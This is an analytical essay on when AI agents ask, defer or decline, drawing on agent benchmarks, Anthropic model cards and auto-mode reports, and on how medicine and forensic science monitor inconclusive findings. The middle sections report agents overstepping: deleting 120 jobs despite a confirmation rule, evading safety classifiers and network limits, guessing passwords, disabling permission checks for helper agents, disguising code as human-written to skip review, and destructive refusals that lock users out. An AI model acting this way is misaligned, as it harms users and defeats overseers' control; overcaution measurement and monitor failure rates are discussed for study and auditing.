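Experimenters can remove something from an agent's instructions to find out which questions it should have asked, which records of real use don't show. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory. In each version, the goal, the context or the rules are missing or ambiguous. Five models attempted every version in four harnesses, the programs that manage an agent's context and tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

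Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped, based on how well the same model and harness did with complete instructions. The agents received no actual answers.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
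| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last column lets us estimate roughly how often the agents asked. When the rules were missing, no run succeeded unless the agent asked, so the whole 3.2% comes from runs in which it did. Given their success rate with complete instructions, agents must have asked in roughly 5% of these runs. The same calculation gives about 30% when the goal was missing. The agents asked much more often when they couldn't proceed than when they could finish the task by doing something forbidden.

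The zero result is harsher than it looks, because the test applied rules that nobody had told the agents about, and an agent can hardly ask about a restriction it has no reason to suspect. But some of the rules protected credentials and private profiles, and a sensible employee would have checked first in those cases.

The harness also made a large difference. On average, the same five models asked in 8.5 to 10.7% of the incomplete runs in three harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. A deferral rate measured in one product is therefore a poor guide to the same model's rate in another.

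Agents also need to ask early. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at fixed points in a task, whether or not the agents had asked for it. The table shows the average chance of at least one success in three attempts on one set of short tasks.

| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input data |
|---|---|---|
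| Never | 40% | 33% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| From the start | 80% | 57% |

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a bound from value-of-information theory, which treats a question as worth asking if the answer is worth more than it costs. If K is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information, then

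value of an answer now ≤ value of an answer at the start × (1 − K)

An agent that has done 70% of its work based on a guess about the goal can recover at most 30% of the value that asking about the goal would have had at the start. Missing input data affects fewer steps, and agents can sometimes find it themselves, so an answer about it keeps its value for longer. These percentages come from small groups of 5 to 28 combinations of model and task, so the exact figures are uncertain.

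In a separate set of 300 sessions, the agents could ask questions themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50% of the way through, when an answer about the goal would have helped very little. Every task in these sessions was missing information, so GPT-5.2's 52% may have been too low, although Gulati and colleagues call it an over-clarifier. The models are from 2025, so their rates are probably out of date.

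More recent models still often ask about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play 44 users, who rephrased 74 web tasks and often left something out. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could ask up to five questions per task. They asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted.

Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't help. On the rephrased requests, the average share of requirements it met went from 43.4% to 42.1%. When it had the complete original instructions for tasks that involved taking an action, the share fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated users answered with constraints that weren't in the task. Better questions would have fixed only some of the failures. Among the runs that did worse than with the original wording, 17% lost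 points only on things the user never mentioned, while in 60% the agent had the relevant information and still got something wrong.

*PersonaCUABench* also found a flaw in how benchmarks score caution. In one task, a simulated user hiring a freelancer wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and the user rated it 5 out of 5, but the automatic checker recorded a failure because the offer hadn't been sent. Stops that the user had requested made up 40% of the worse results on tasks that required an action. Developers who train or choose agents by such scores will favour agents that continue without stopping.

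How often an agent asks is also a poor training target on its own. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to ask, found that methods with similar rates of asking about vague instructions differed substantially in how accurately they judged whether a question was needed. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, while the burden on users grew. Yet *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents left to decide for themselves often fail to ask necessary questions, so a developer may need to cut some questions and add others.

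### When agents do more than the user wanted

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls an agent overeager if it understands the user's goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. In one example adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (versions of the code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only their own copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

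The agent in the first example may have known exactly what its command would do and misjudged only what the user had authorised.

In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal. It also describes the model trying to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Analyses of the model's internal activations indicate that it recognises such actions as transgressive while taking them. If so, better calibration wouldn't be enough to prevent them, because the model already has the information it needs to stop.

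Anthropic also monitored internal use of Claude Opus 5, including some test runs. It found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in under 0.01% of completions (single responses by the model within a longer session). In one case, the model reasoned its way to a narrow reading of its instructions, fetched a web page with a command they prohibited, and didn't tell the user. In another, an early version guessed common passwords after a service accidentally logged it out.

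Anthropic gives the same ceiling of 0.01% for how often Mythos 5.1 misrepresented what a user had authorised or worked around a restriction. It tried to launch helper agents with permission checks turned off less than 0.001% of the time.

These rates sound negligible partly because they are measured across all completions. If each session has 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% could affect up to 2% of sessions. Most completions also never run into a restriction. If only one in 1,000 does, 0.01% of all completions could be 10% of the cases where the model had a restriction to work around. The monitor can also miss incidents, and if it catches half of them, the true rate is twice the reported one.

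A rate per restricted action would be much more useful than one per completion. An auditor could measure it by placing the agent in situations where it should stop and counting how often it does.

In one simulated session from Anthropic's automated audits, Opus 5 had a standing reminder that deleting data required confirmation in the current turn. It quoted the reminder in its reasoning, treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient, and deleted 120 jobs. Across the audits, Opus 5 was much less reckless with tools than Opus 4.8, but it ignored explicit constraints about as often.

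Anthropic's review of Opus 5's training found frequent smaller oversteps, in which the model added fixes, tests and files that nobody had requested. When one user asked only for an explanation of some code, the model noticed a bug, considered asking whether to fix it, and then fixed it without asking. It limited the harm by telling the user and offering to undo the change.

### Approval fatigue

A developer could try to prevent this by making the agent ask before every command that might do damage. Claude Code asked for such approval by default until August 2026, and users approved 97% of the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the high rate suggests that many people were approving by reflex, but careful reviewers would also have approved 97% of the commands if that many were fine.

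An experiment in the same article provides much better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

At that level of attention, an approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe. Suppose 1 in 100 prompts is for a dangerous command and reviewers approve all the harmless ones. If a reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous commands, an approved command has about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If the reviewer catches 5%, the chance is 0.95%, compared with 1% without any review.

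The cost rule assumed that the user always answers correctly. If the user catches only a share q of the mistakes, asking is worthwhile when

p < 1 − c / (q × C)

If the reviewer catches only 5% of mistakes when asked (q = 5%), a $2 question is never worth asking to avoid a $20 mistake, because it prevents at most $1 of expected harm. For a $2,000 mistake, the confidence below which the agent should ask falls from 99.9% to 98%. The agent should therefore ask a tired reviewer less often, even though its actions are as dangerous as before. Each unnecessary question also makes the user a little less attentive to the next one, and the $2 doesn't include that effect.

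The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users do. Real users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. The gap suggests that people do read some questions, though plans may simply contain more to object to. An agent that asks once about a plan to delete three folders will probably get a more considered answer than one that asks separately about 300 files.

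Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model check risky actions and block those that seem dangerous or unauthorised. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Testers blocked only six of the commands it allowed.

The checker's record on real mistakes is less certain. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of overeager ones. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to the action, much as Opus 5 did before deleting the 120 jobs.

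In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post responding to the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe. He points out that the checker still let through 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

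Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Anyone comparing deferral rates from before and after August 2026 would see a large drop that may not reflect any change in the model's judgement.

### Declining without working against the user

An agent with access to someone's systems can also do harm in the way it declines. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives three examples: locking a user out of their own system, leaving notes that stop other agents from finishing the task, and switching to a weaker model that attackers can manipulate more easily. The post argues that an agent should simply stop and say that it won't or can't continue. Banning an account or contacting the authorities should be up to the company that provides the agent.

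The most convincing reason is that attackers can trigger refusals. If an agent locks out anyone who appears to be doing something terrible, an attacker can get an innocent user locked out by planting a file that makes them look guilty. Switching to an older model when a safeguard triggers carries a similar risk. In Anthropic's browser tests of Fable 5.1, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against these older models.

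False alarms also do far more damage when a refusal is destructive. In the earlier example of a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, more than ten harmless users lose a session for every harmful one. That may be tolerable if each loses ten minutes, but it is much worse if each loses access to a company's systems for a day, or if the system holds a hospital's medical records, as in the post's example. Serious criminals would suffer least, because they can run the agent on an isolated machine where it has nothing to lock.

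The post also argues that training agents to sabotage some users could teach the agents that harming people is acceptable whenever they think it is justified. This is plausible, but the post offers no experimental evidence for it.

An agent that stops without intervening may allow a disaster it could have prevented. The post allows for "certain very extreme cases" but doesn't define them. An agent would need to be extremely sure before acting against its user, by the same rule that applies to deleting records. It usually sees only part of the situation, and someone may have arranged that part to mislead it. Alerting the provider preserves most of the benefit of intervening and leaves the decision to people who can check the facts.

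Stopping can do damage too. An agent that quits halfway through moving a customer database may leave both copies unusable. It should raise its doubts before it starts, when stopping does the least harm. If a problem appears midway, it should restore the old copy where safe, then tell the user what it changed and what it left undone.

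## How medicine and forensic science monitor inconclusive findings

Doctors and forensic examiners also have to decide when to say they can't tell. In some of their fields, professional bodies set limits on how often they should say so, and researchers have studied what a high or low rate means.

### Thyroid biopsies

Lumps in the thyroid, a gland in the neck, are common, and about 4 to 6.5% of them are cancerous, according to *The Role of Cytology, Histology and Molecular Pathology in the Diagnostic Process*. To check one, a doctor draws out cells with a fine needle and a pathologist examines them under a microscope. Many pathologists report the result using the Bethesda system, which has six categories: nondiagnostic, benign, atypia of undetermined significance (AUS), follicular neoplasm, suspicious for malignancy, and malignant. They choose AUS when the cells look abnormal, but not abnormal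 enough for one of the more worrying categories.

The recommended upper limit for atypia of undetermined significance (AUS) was 7% of thyroid biopsy results in 2009 and rose to 10% in 2017. The 2023 edition of the Bethesda system keeps it at 10%, as Bagıs, Can and colleagues (2024) report in *A Comprehensive Approach to the Thyroid Bethesda Category III (AUS)*. That edition also gives an expected cancer rate for AUS lumps of 22% on average, with a range of 13 to 30%.

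Actual rates vary much more widely. *Thyroid Bethesda Category AUS/FLUS in Our Microscopes* cites a range of 0.8 to 28% in the larger analyses, and an average of 8.6% in a 2016 survey by the College of American Pathologists. It also cites one institution's rise from 4 to 8% after the Bethesda system came in. Having an official category for uncertainty may have encouraged pathologists to report it, much as specifying an abstention reply in a prompt makes a model abstain more.

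A laboratory with an AUS rate of 18% may have overcautious pathologists, or it may receive harder samples. One way to tell is to divide the number of AUS results by the number of malignant ones. Krane and colleagues proposed this ratio in 2012 and suggested that it should not exceed about 3. Suppose two laboratories both report AUS for 12% of samples, but the first reports cancer in 8% and the second in 2%. Their ratios are 1.5 and 6. The first laboratory probably receives more worrying lumps, but that is a much less likely explanation for the second laboratory's AUS rate.

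The figures in *Modified Bethesda system informing cytopathologic adequacy improves malignancy risk stratification* show why the ratio is useful. Of 1,446 adequate samples, 159 (11%) were AUS, just over the limit. But 348 were malignant, so the ratio of AUS to malignant results was only 0.46. With so much cancer among the samples, an 11% AUS rate is weak evidence of overcaution. The low ratio doesn't rule out overcaution, though, because many obvious cancers would lower it even if the pathologists were too hesitant about benign lumps.

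Surgery gives better evidence because a pathologist can then examine the whole lump. Suppose two laboratories each report AUS for 15% of samples. At the first, 5% of those lumps turn out to be cancer, and at the second, 25% do. The first is probably overcautious, since nearly all of its uncertain lumps were benign. The second is within the expected range, which suggests that its samples were hard to classify. If 60% of its uncertain lumps were cancer, its pathologists might be reporting suspicious lumps as uncertain.

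However, surgeons remove only the lumps that worry them most. The next table gives three sets of results. The first is from the 159 AUS samples above, and the other two are from *Rate of malignancy for thyroid nodules with AUS/FLUS cytopathology*, which compares a Canadian centre with centres elsewhere.

| | AUS lumps in the count | Removed | Cancerous | Share of removed lumps | Share of all lumps |
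|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 159 AUS samples | 159 | 39 | 20 | 51% | 13% |
| Canadian centre | 182 | 95 | 24 | 25% | 13% |
| South Korean series | 687 | 96 | 70 | 73% | 10% |

The last column assumes that none of the remaining lumps were cancerous, so it is a minimum. The column before it is probably too high, because surgeons don't choose patients at random. The three groups look almost the same by the minimum, but the South Korean rate is nearly three times the Canadian one by the other measure. Much of that gap could come from how the surgeons chose their patients. An auditor who looked only at declined requests that users had complained about would have the same selection problem.

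A limit on one category can also miss uncertainty that pathologists report in another. The laboratory in *Performance of Two‐Tiered Subclassification of Atypia of Undetermined Significance* had an AUS rate of only 3.8%, well under the limit, but it reported another 15.8% of samples as nondiagnostic, so almost a fifth of samples gave no clear answer. The study suggests that the nondiagnostic rate may partly explain the low AUS rate.

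### Mammography

In breast screening, radiologists examine an X-ray of each woman's breasts and either clear her or recall her for more tests. A recall means that the radiologist isn't willing to clear her on the images available, not that she has been diagnosed with cancer.

Recommended limits on the share of women recalled vary by country and are lower for later screens, partly because radiologists can compare the new images with old ones.

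| | First screen | Later screens |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | below 2.5% overall | below 2.5% overall |
| United Kingdom | below 7% | below 3% |
| European guidelines of 2006 | below 5% | below 3% |

These figures come from van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*. They note that the newer European guidelines give no target, and that one American study put the best recall rate at 7 to 9% and another at 12 to 14%. Screening intervals, equipment and cancer rates differ between programmes, so a target from one may be wrong for another.

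Van der Waal and colleagues also worked out what would happen if Dutch radiologists recalled more women or fewer. During their normal work, 21 radiologists scored how suspicious each mammogram looked on a sliding scale. Five years later, the team checked which women had developed cancer within two years of the screen. Because every mammogram had a score, they could calculate the effect of moving the cut-off for recall, just as one can draw a risk-coverage curve for an assistant.

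The radiologists recommended recall after 2.26% of their 40,829 readings, and about one in four of those women had cancer. The next table gives the predicted effect of changing the recall rate, per 1,000 readings. False alarms are recalls of women who did not have cancer.

| Change in recall rate | Change in cancers found | Change in false alarms | False alarms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point lower | −0.65 | −9.4 | 14 |
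| 0.5 points lower | −0.27 | −4.7 | 18 |
| 0.5 points higher | +0.14 | +4.9 | 35 |
| 1 point higher | +0.29 | +9.7 | 33 |

On average, the radiologists raised about three false alarms for each cancer they found, but finding one more cancer would take about 35 extra false alarms.

Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists' recall rate is about the best one, because the curve of cancers found against recalls bends sharply there. This is a weak argument, since where a curve bends most depends on the scale of the graph, and the graph doesn't show how bad a false alarm is. The table supports a more limited conclusion, that the current rate is about right for anyone who thinks finding a cancer is worth between 18 and 35 false alarms. Someone who would accept 50 should want a higher rate. The team itself says the choice is ultimately a matter of policy.

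A recall rate can also be too low. Dutch radiologists used to recall about 1% of women, and an earlier study led to advice to double that rate. In England, Blanks, Wallis and colleagues analysed 11.3 million screening tests and reported at the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018* that cancer detection falls increasingly as recall rates drop below 4.6% at first screens and 2.6% at later ones. *An analysis of screen-detected invasive cancers by grade* reports that radiologists find very few extra cancers above 7% at first screens and 4% at later ones, and that those are mainly less aggressive growths that have not spread out of the milk ducts. The English evidence therefore supports both a minimum and a maximum recall rate, whereas the thyroid recommendation sets only a maximum.

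Breast screening programmes also check what happens to the women they clear. Some develop an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed before the next screen. A radiologist who recalls few women but misses few cancers is probably skilled, while one with the same recall rate and many interval cancers is probably clearing women too readily. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* found that all 11 breast screening guidelines it reviewed use the recall rate, 10 use the cancer detection rate and 7 use the interval cancer rate.

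The American College of Radiology's reporting system, BI-RADS, also limits the reasons for giving an incomplete result. Its 2025 version separates women who need more images from women whose earlier images the radiologist needs to see. *BI-RADS v2025* (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026) adds that radiologists who already have a suspicious finding should report it without delay rather than call the result incomplete.

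### Firearms examination

A gun leaves fine marks on the bullets it fires. Firearms examiners compare these marks under a microscope to judge whether two bullets came from the same gun. They can report an identification (the same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result.

Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, tested 173 American examiners on bullets and cartridge cases from known guns. Tests of this kind are called black-box studies, because they record the examiners' answers and not their reasoning. The team chose guns and ammunition that would make the comparisons difficult. These are the results for bullets, without the few that examiners found unsuitable or recorded unclearly:

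| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Share inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 20% |
| Different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 65% |

In 2,842 comparisons of bullets from different guns, examiners wrongly declared a match only 20 times. But they ruled out a match in only about a third of the comparisons and gave no definite answer in most of the rest.

Difficult samples and policy each explain part of the inconclusive rate. About 7% of the examiners worked under rules that forbid ruling out a gun based on microscopic marks alone. When samples came from two different guns of the same model, those examiners could not give the right answer, however clear the marks were. Similarly, if an assistant has a rule against discussing a subject, its decline rate on that subject doesn't show what it knows.

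The examiners knew they were in a study, which may have made them more cautious than usual. The Houston Forensic Science Center avoided this by hiding mock cases in its examiners' ordinary work. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report in *Blind testing in firearms* that from 2015 to 2021, Houston's examiners produced no unsatisfactory results but called 40.3% of the comparisons with a definite true answer inconclusive. Volunteers' caution therefore does not fully explain high rates of inconclusive findings, although some of the mock evidence was of poor quality.

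Inconclusive results also show differences in difficulty that error rates miss. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) tested 228 examiners on cartridge cases from two models of pistol. When both cases came from the same gun, examiners called the comparison inconclusive 12.4% of the time for the Beretta, which leaves fewer marks, and 0.7% of the time for the HiPoint. Error rates for the two models were similar and very low.

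### Right, wrong or neither

There is no agreement on how inconclusive findings should count toward an examiner's error rate, and the choice of method changes the rate greatly. The next table shows the error rates that four methods produce for the bullets in Monson and colleagues' study.

| Inconclusive results count as | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.7% | 2.9% |
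| Neither, and are left out | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Half wrong | 33% | 13% |
| Wrong | 66% | 23% |

Monson and colleagues used the first method, which leaves inconclusive results in the total but never counts them as errors. They argue that an examiner who says "inconclusive" has made no claim about the gun and so cannot be wrong. Bullets often carry too few marks for a definite answer, and guessing could help convict an innocent person. Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019) use decision theory in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* to argue that an inconclusive result can be the best choice available. This is the same reasoning as Chow's rule, with a false identification as the serious error.

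The critics reply that examiners can use the inconclusive category to avoid hard decisions. Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer is an error if the evidence contains enough information for a definite one. They proposed that a panel of experts, or the majority of examiners in a study, should decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Scurich has since written that inconclusive results are not "a pass". *The Neglected Error* (2024) applies this argument to eliminations, noting that an examiner who reports "inconclusive" instead of wrongly ruling out a gun lowers the measured rate of false negatives.

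The critics are right that a method can have a low error rate without being useful. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a method that returns "inconclusive" every time and so never makes an error. But a majority vote is an unreliable way to judge which answers are correct. In a palm print study cited by Monson and colleagues, 45 identifications went against a consensus that the prints came from different people, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

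Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2021), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, compared several firearms studies and found that inconclusive rates differed sharply between regions with different training and reporting customs. They also distinguished two questions that need separate error rates. One is how often examiners wrongly match bullets from different guns, which can be used to judge a method. This happened 0.7% of the time in Monson and colleagues' study. The other is how often examiners' identifications are wrong, which a court needs to know when it has heard an identification. In the same study, 20 of 1,096 identifications were wrong, or 1.8%. Swofford and colleagues object that the second rate depends on how many matching pairs the researchers included.

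None of the four scoring methods gives examiners a sensible incentive. Counting inconclusive results as right rewards never answering, and counting them as wrong rewards guessing, as accuracy-only tests of language models do. Giving them half credit works like a true/false test with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, where declining never helps. Leaving inconclusive results out of the score rewards examiners for answering only the easiest comparisons.

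Swofford and colleagues recommend publishing the full table of answers for matching and non-matching pairs. They also distinguish whether an answer is correct from whether it is appropriate, meaning that the examiner followed the written procedure. An inconclusive answer is neither correct nor incorrect, but it is inappropriate if the evidence met the procedure's criteria for a definite answer. This distinction is the most useful proposal in the dispute because it lets a laboratory criticise unnecessary caution without counting it as incorrect. It works only if the laboratory's written criteria are clear enough to check answers against.

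Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, try to work out how far inconclusive answers come from cautious examiners and how far from difficult items. Suppose eight examiners each compare the same four pairs of bullets, and a quarter of all their answers are inconclusive. If two examiners answered "inconclusive" every time and the other six never did, the reason is those two examiners' caution. If all eight gave that answer for one pair and never for the rest, the reason is that the pair is difficult to compare.

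Real results fall between these extremes, so Luby and Kadane compare how much the inconclusive rate varies between examiners with how much it varies between items. For bullets from different guns, differences between examiners accounted for 87% of the variation, even when examiners who never eliminated a gun on microscopic marks were left out. In another study, of fingerprints from different fingers, they accounted for 20%. Luby and Kadane then count the examiners' share of the inconclusive results as failures. For the bullets, the failure rate is then 51%, compared with an error rate of 0.8% when inconclusive results count as correct.

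Biedermann, in *‘Inconclusives’* (2026), welcomes the attention to individual examiners but objects to treating any of these answers as potential errors. To call one a failure, someone has to decide that the examiner should have answered, which is a value judgement. The method would also miss overcaution that every examiner shared equally, because their rates would not differ and all the inconclusive answers would be attributed to the items. For the same reason, comparing several assistants on the same questions could miss a shared habit of declining too often.

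### What carries over to an assistant

Thyroid pathologists and breast radiologists can learn something from their rate of inconclusive findings because they have an expected range for it, know what happened to their patients, and make some allowance for differences in the patients they receive. The *2023 European Thyroid Association Clinical Practice Guidelines for thyroid nodule management*, for example, recommend that hospitals calculate the cancer risk of each category from their own patients. Firearms examiners still disagree about what their rate means because they have no agreed range and seldom find out which gun fired a bullet.

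An auditor can use the same three things to judge an assistant, with an adjustment for case mix, but a single limit like the 10% for AUS would make little sense. A thyroid laboratory examines one kind of sample, while an assistant gets tax questions, coding tasks and requests for medical advice. Each kind of request needs its own range, because a low overall rate can hide a very high one in a single subject, as it did for biologists using Claude Fable 5.

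The lack of follow-up after an assistant declines is a bigger problem. An AUS result usually leads to a repeat biopsy, a genetic test, an operation or regular checks, and a woman recalled by a radiologist has more images taken. But a user whose question is declined may close the window. Nobody records whether they found the answer elsewhere, and there is no registry of people who suffered because an assistant was too cautious.

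For factual questions, an auditor can avoid the bias that comes from checking only selected cases more easily than a doctor can. A surgeon can't remove every uncertain lump just to check the pathologist's judgement, but an auditor can make the assistant answer every question it declined and see how many it gets right. This doesn't help with refusals meant to prevent harm, because a forced answer doesn't show what the user would have done with it.

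Assistants also lack the variety of opinion that protects patients. In the Netherlands, two radiologists read each mammogram, and one may notice what the other missed. Among the firearms examiners, 80% made no errors on bullets, so most of the mistakes came from a few people whom a laboratory could retrain. All copies of an assistant share the same habits, so a second copy is poorly suited to checking the first, and a wrong threshold for declining affects every user at once.

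## Auditing an assistant for overcaution and overactivity

An audit compares the requests an assistant declined with the ones it should have declined. The same steps work for all four kinds of declining, although the last step uses different evidence for each.

1. Write down what counts as each kind of declining, including how to count partial answers and clarifying questions.
2. Draw a random sample of real requests. Add test sets for requests that are too rare to turn up in it, such as dangerous ones.
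3. Sort the requests by type and difficulty.
4. State how much each kind of mistake costs compared with the value of a good answer.
5. Predict how often a calibrated assistant facing those costs would decline each group of requests.
6. Measure how often the assistant actually declines them.
7. Examine a sample of the declined requests and a sample of the fulfilled ones.

Auditors have to set the penalties for overcaution and overactivity before they measure how the assistant behaves. An auditor who already knows that the assistant declines 40% of questions can easily find a penalty that makes 40% the right rate.

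An audit should measure a question's difficulty independently of the assistant's own behaviour, such as by how often people or other models get it right. If "hard" just means that the assistant declined, the hard group will always have a decline rate of 100%.

The definitions also have to separate declining from technical failure. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, counts the model's refusals separately from the provider's blocks and sets technical errors aside. Refusals in the test also varied between runs, so an auditor should send each request several times.

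To predict the decline rate, the auditor needs a calibrated estimate of the assistant's chance of being right on each question. Getting these estimates requires a sample of questions with known answers. The predicted decline rate is the share of estimates that fall below the threshold. If the assistant passes the monotonicity check, the auditor can also use Chow's formula to predict its errors from its declines.

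### The forced-answer test

When the assistant declines factual questions, the auditor can ask each one again in a new conversation, tell the assistant to give its best answer however unsure it is, and grade the replies.

Suppose the threshold for answering is 50%, and an assistant that declined 300 questions gets 180 of them right when it has to answer. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, those answers would have earned 180 − 120 = 60 points, while declining earned nothing, so the assistant was overcautious. Its 60% accuracy on these questions has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be above the threshold by luck.

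At a threshold of 75%, where the penalty is 3, the same answers would have scored −180 points (180 − 3 × 120), so the test results can't be interpreted without knowing how heavily to penalize errors.

Several experiments allow a version of this test. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 true/false logic questions with "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. When the researchers removed that option and repeated the questions the models had answered "Unknown", the models got about 66% right. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o would have correctly answered about 60% of the questions it declined.

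Other models were more justified in declining. Mohamadi and colleagues took 154 mathematics problems that a model trained with a penalty of 1 had declined and gave them to a version trained with no penalty, which almost never declines. That version solved 33.6% of them, compared with 88.5% of the whole set. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, one small model declined 483 of 500 factual questions, and when forced to answer those, it was right 32% of the time.

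| Declined questions | Right when forced | Right by pure guessing | Points per 100 forced answers, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false logic | 66% | 50% | +32 |
| Four-option factual | about 60% | 25% | about +20 |
| Mathematics | 34% | almost 0% | about −32 |
| Short factual | 32% | almost 0% | −36 |

Guessing inflates the scores in the first two rows. A model that had learned the answers to 32% of the true/false questions and guessed at random on the rest would also get 66% right.

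Forced answers aren't always the ones the assistant would have given if it weren't forced. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the option to abstain, its original choice was still its top choice among the options other than abstaining on only 82% of questions. The assistant also needs the same documents and search tools as before, or the test will measure a different product.

Auditors cannot rely on an assistant's own explanation of why it declined. Ling and colleagues asked their models whether they had been unable to answer or the question had no answer. The models gave the second explanation at least 94.6% of the time, although every question had an answer and they could often find it.

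### What an average can hide

Low average accuracy on declined questions can hide some that the assistant should have answered. Suppose the assistant declined 300 questions and would have answered 105 of them (35%) correctly. At a threshold of 50%, where a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, answering them all would have lost 90 points. But the 300 could include 60 questions that the assistant would get right 90% of the time. It would then get 54 of those 60 right, and 51 (21%) of the other 240. Answering only the 60 would have earned 54 − 6 = 48 points.

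Something like this seems to have happened in Moon's experiments. At a threshold of 50%, an external filter released far more answers than the models gave with the "I abstain" line, and 71% of the released answers were right.

An average above the threshold is more informative. If the declined questions have an average accuracy of 60%, they can't all have a chance of a correct answer below 50%, so the assistant should have answered at least some of them. It could still have been right to decline 150 of the 300, if half had a 90% chance and half had a 30% chance.

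If the assistant's average accuracy on the questions it answered is below the threshold, it should have declined some of them. Even if the average is above the threshold, the assistant may have guessed at many questions it should have declined.

### Checking the marginal cases

Researchers who test for discrimination have the same difficulty with averages. Outcome tests compare how often a decision succeeds for different groups, such as how often police searches find contraband. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone with a chance of at least 10%, so they find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers.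 They use the same threshold for everyone, but the lower success rate makes it look as if they search black drivers on weaker suspicion.

The averages are misleading because they depend on drivers far from the threshold. Only marginal cases, those close to the threshold, show where it lies.

An assistant can also look more cautious about one subject than another when it applies the same threshold to both. Suppose it declines history and tax questions whenever its chance of being right is below 50%, and that chance is 45% for most of the history questions it declines but 5% for most of the tax questions. If an auditor makes it answer the questions it declined, it will get a much larger share of the history questions right, so it will look far more cautious about history.

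Comparing approval rates together with success rates helps detect unequal standards. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) prove that if a bank lends to one group less often and that group repays more reliably, the bank must be holding it to a higher standard, as long as the group's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of repayment rises. This condition roughly holds when both groups are equally hard to judge. When they aren't, the test can wrongly find a double standard, as in one of their examples, where the bank uses a 50% threshold for everyone but lends to 50% of one group and 38% of the other, with repayment rates of 62% and 67%.

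The same comparison is useful across languages. If an assistant declines more medical questions in Swahili than in English, and a larger share of the answers it does give in Swahili are right, it is probably applying a stricter threshold to Swahili speakers. If a smaller share are right, it may know less in Swahili. Ravikumar recommends reporting the abstention rate and the accuracy of the answers given for each group of users, on questions of matched difficulty, because an overall abstention rate would hide the difference.

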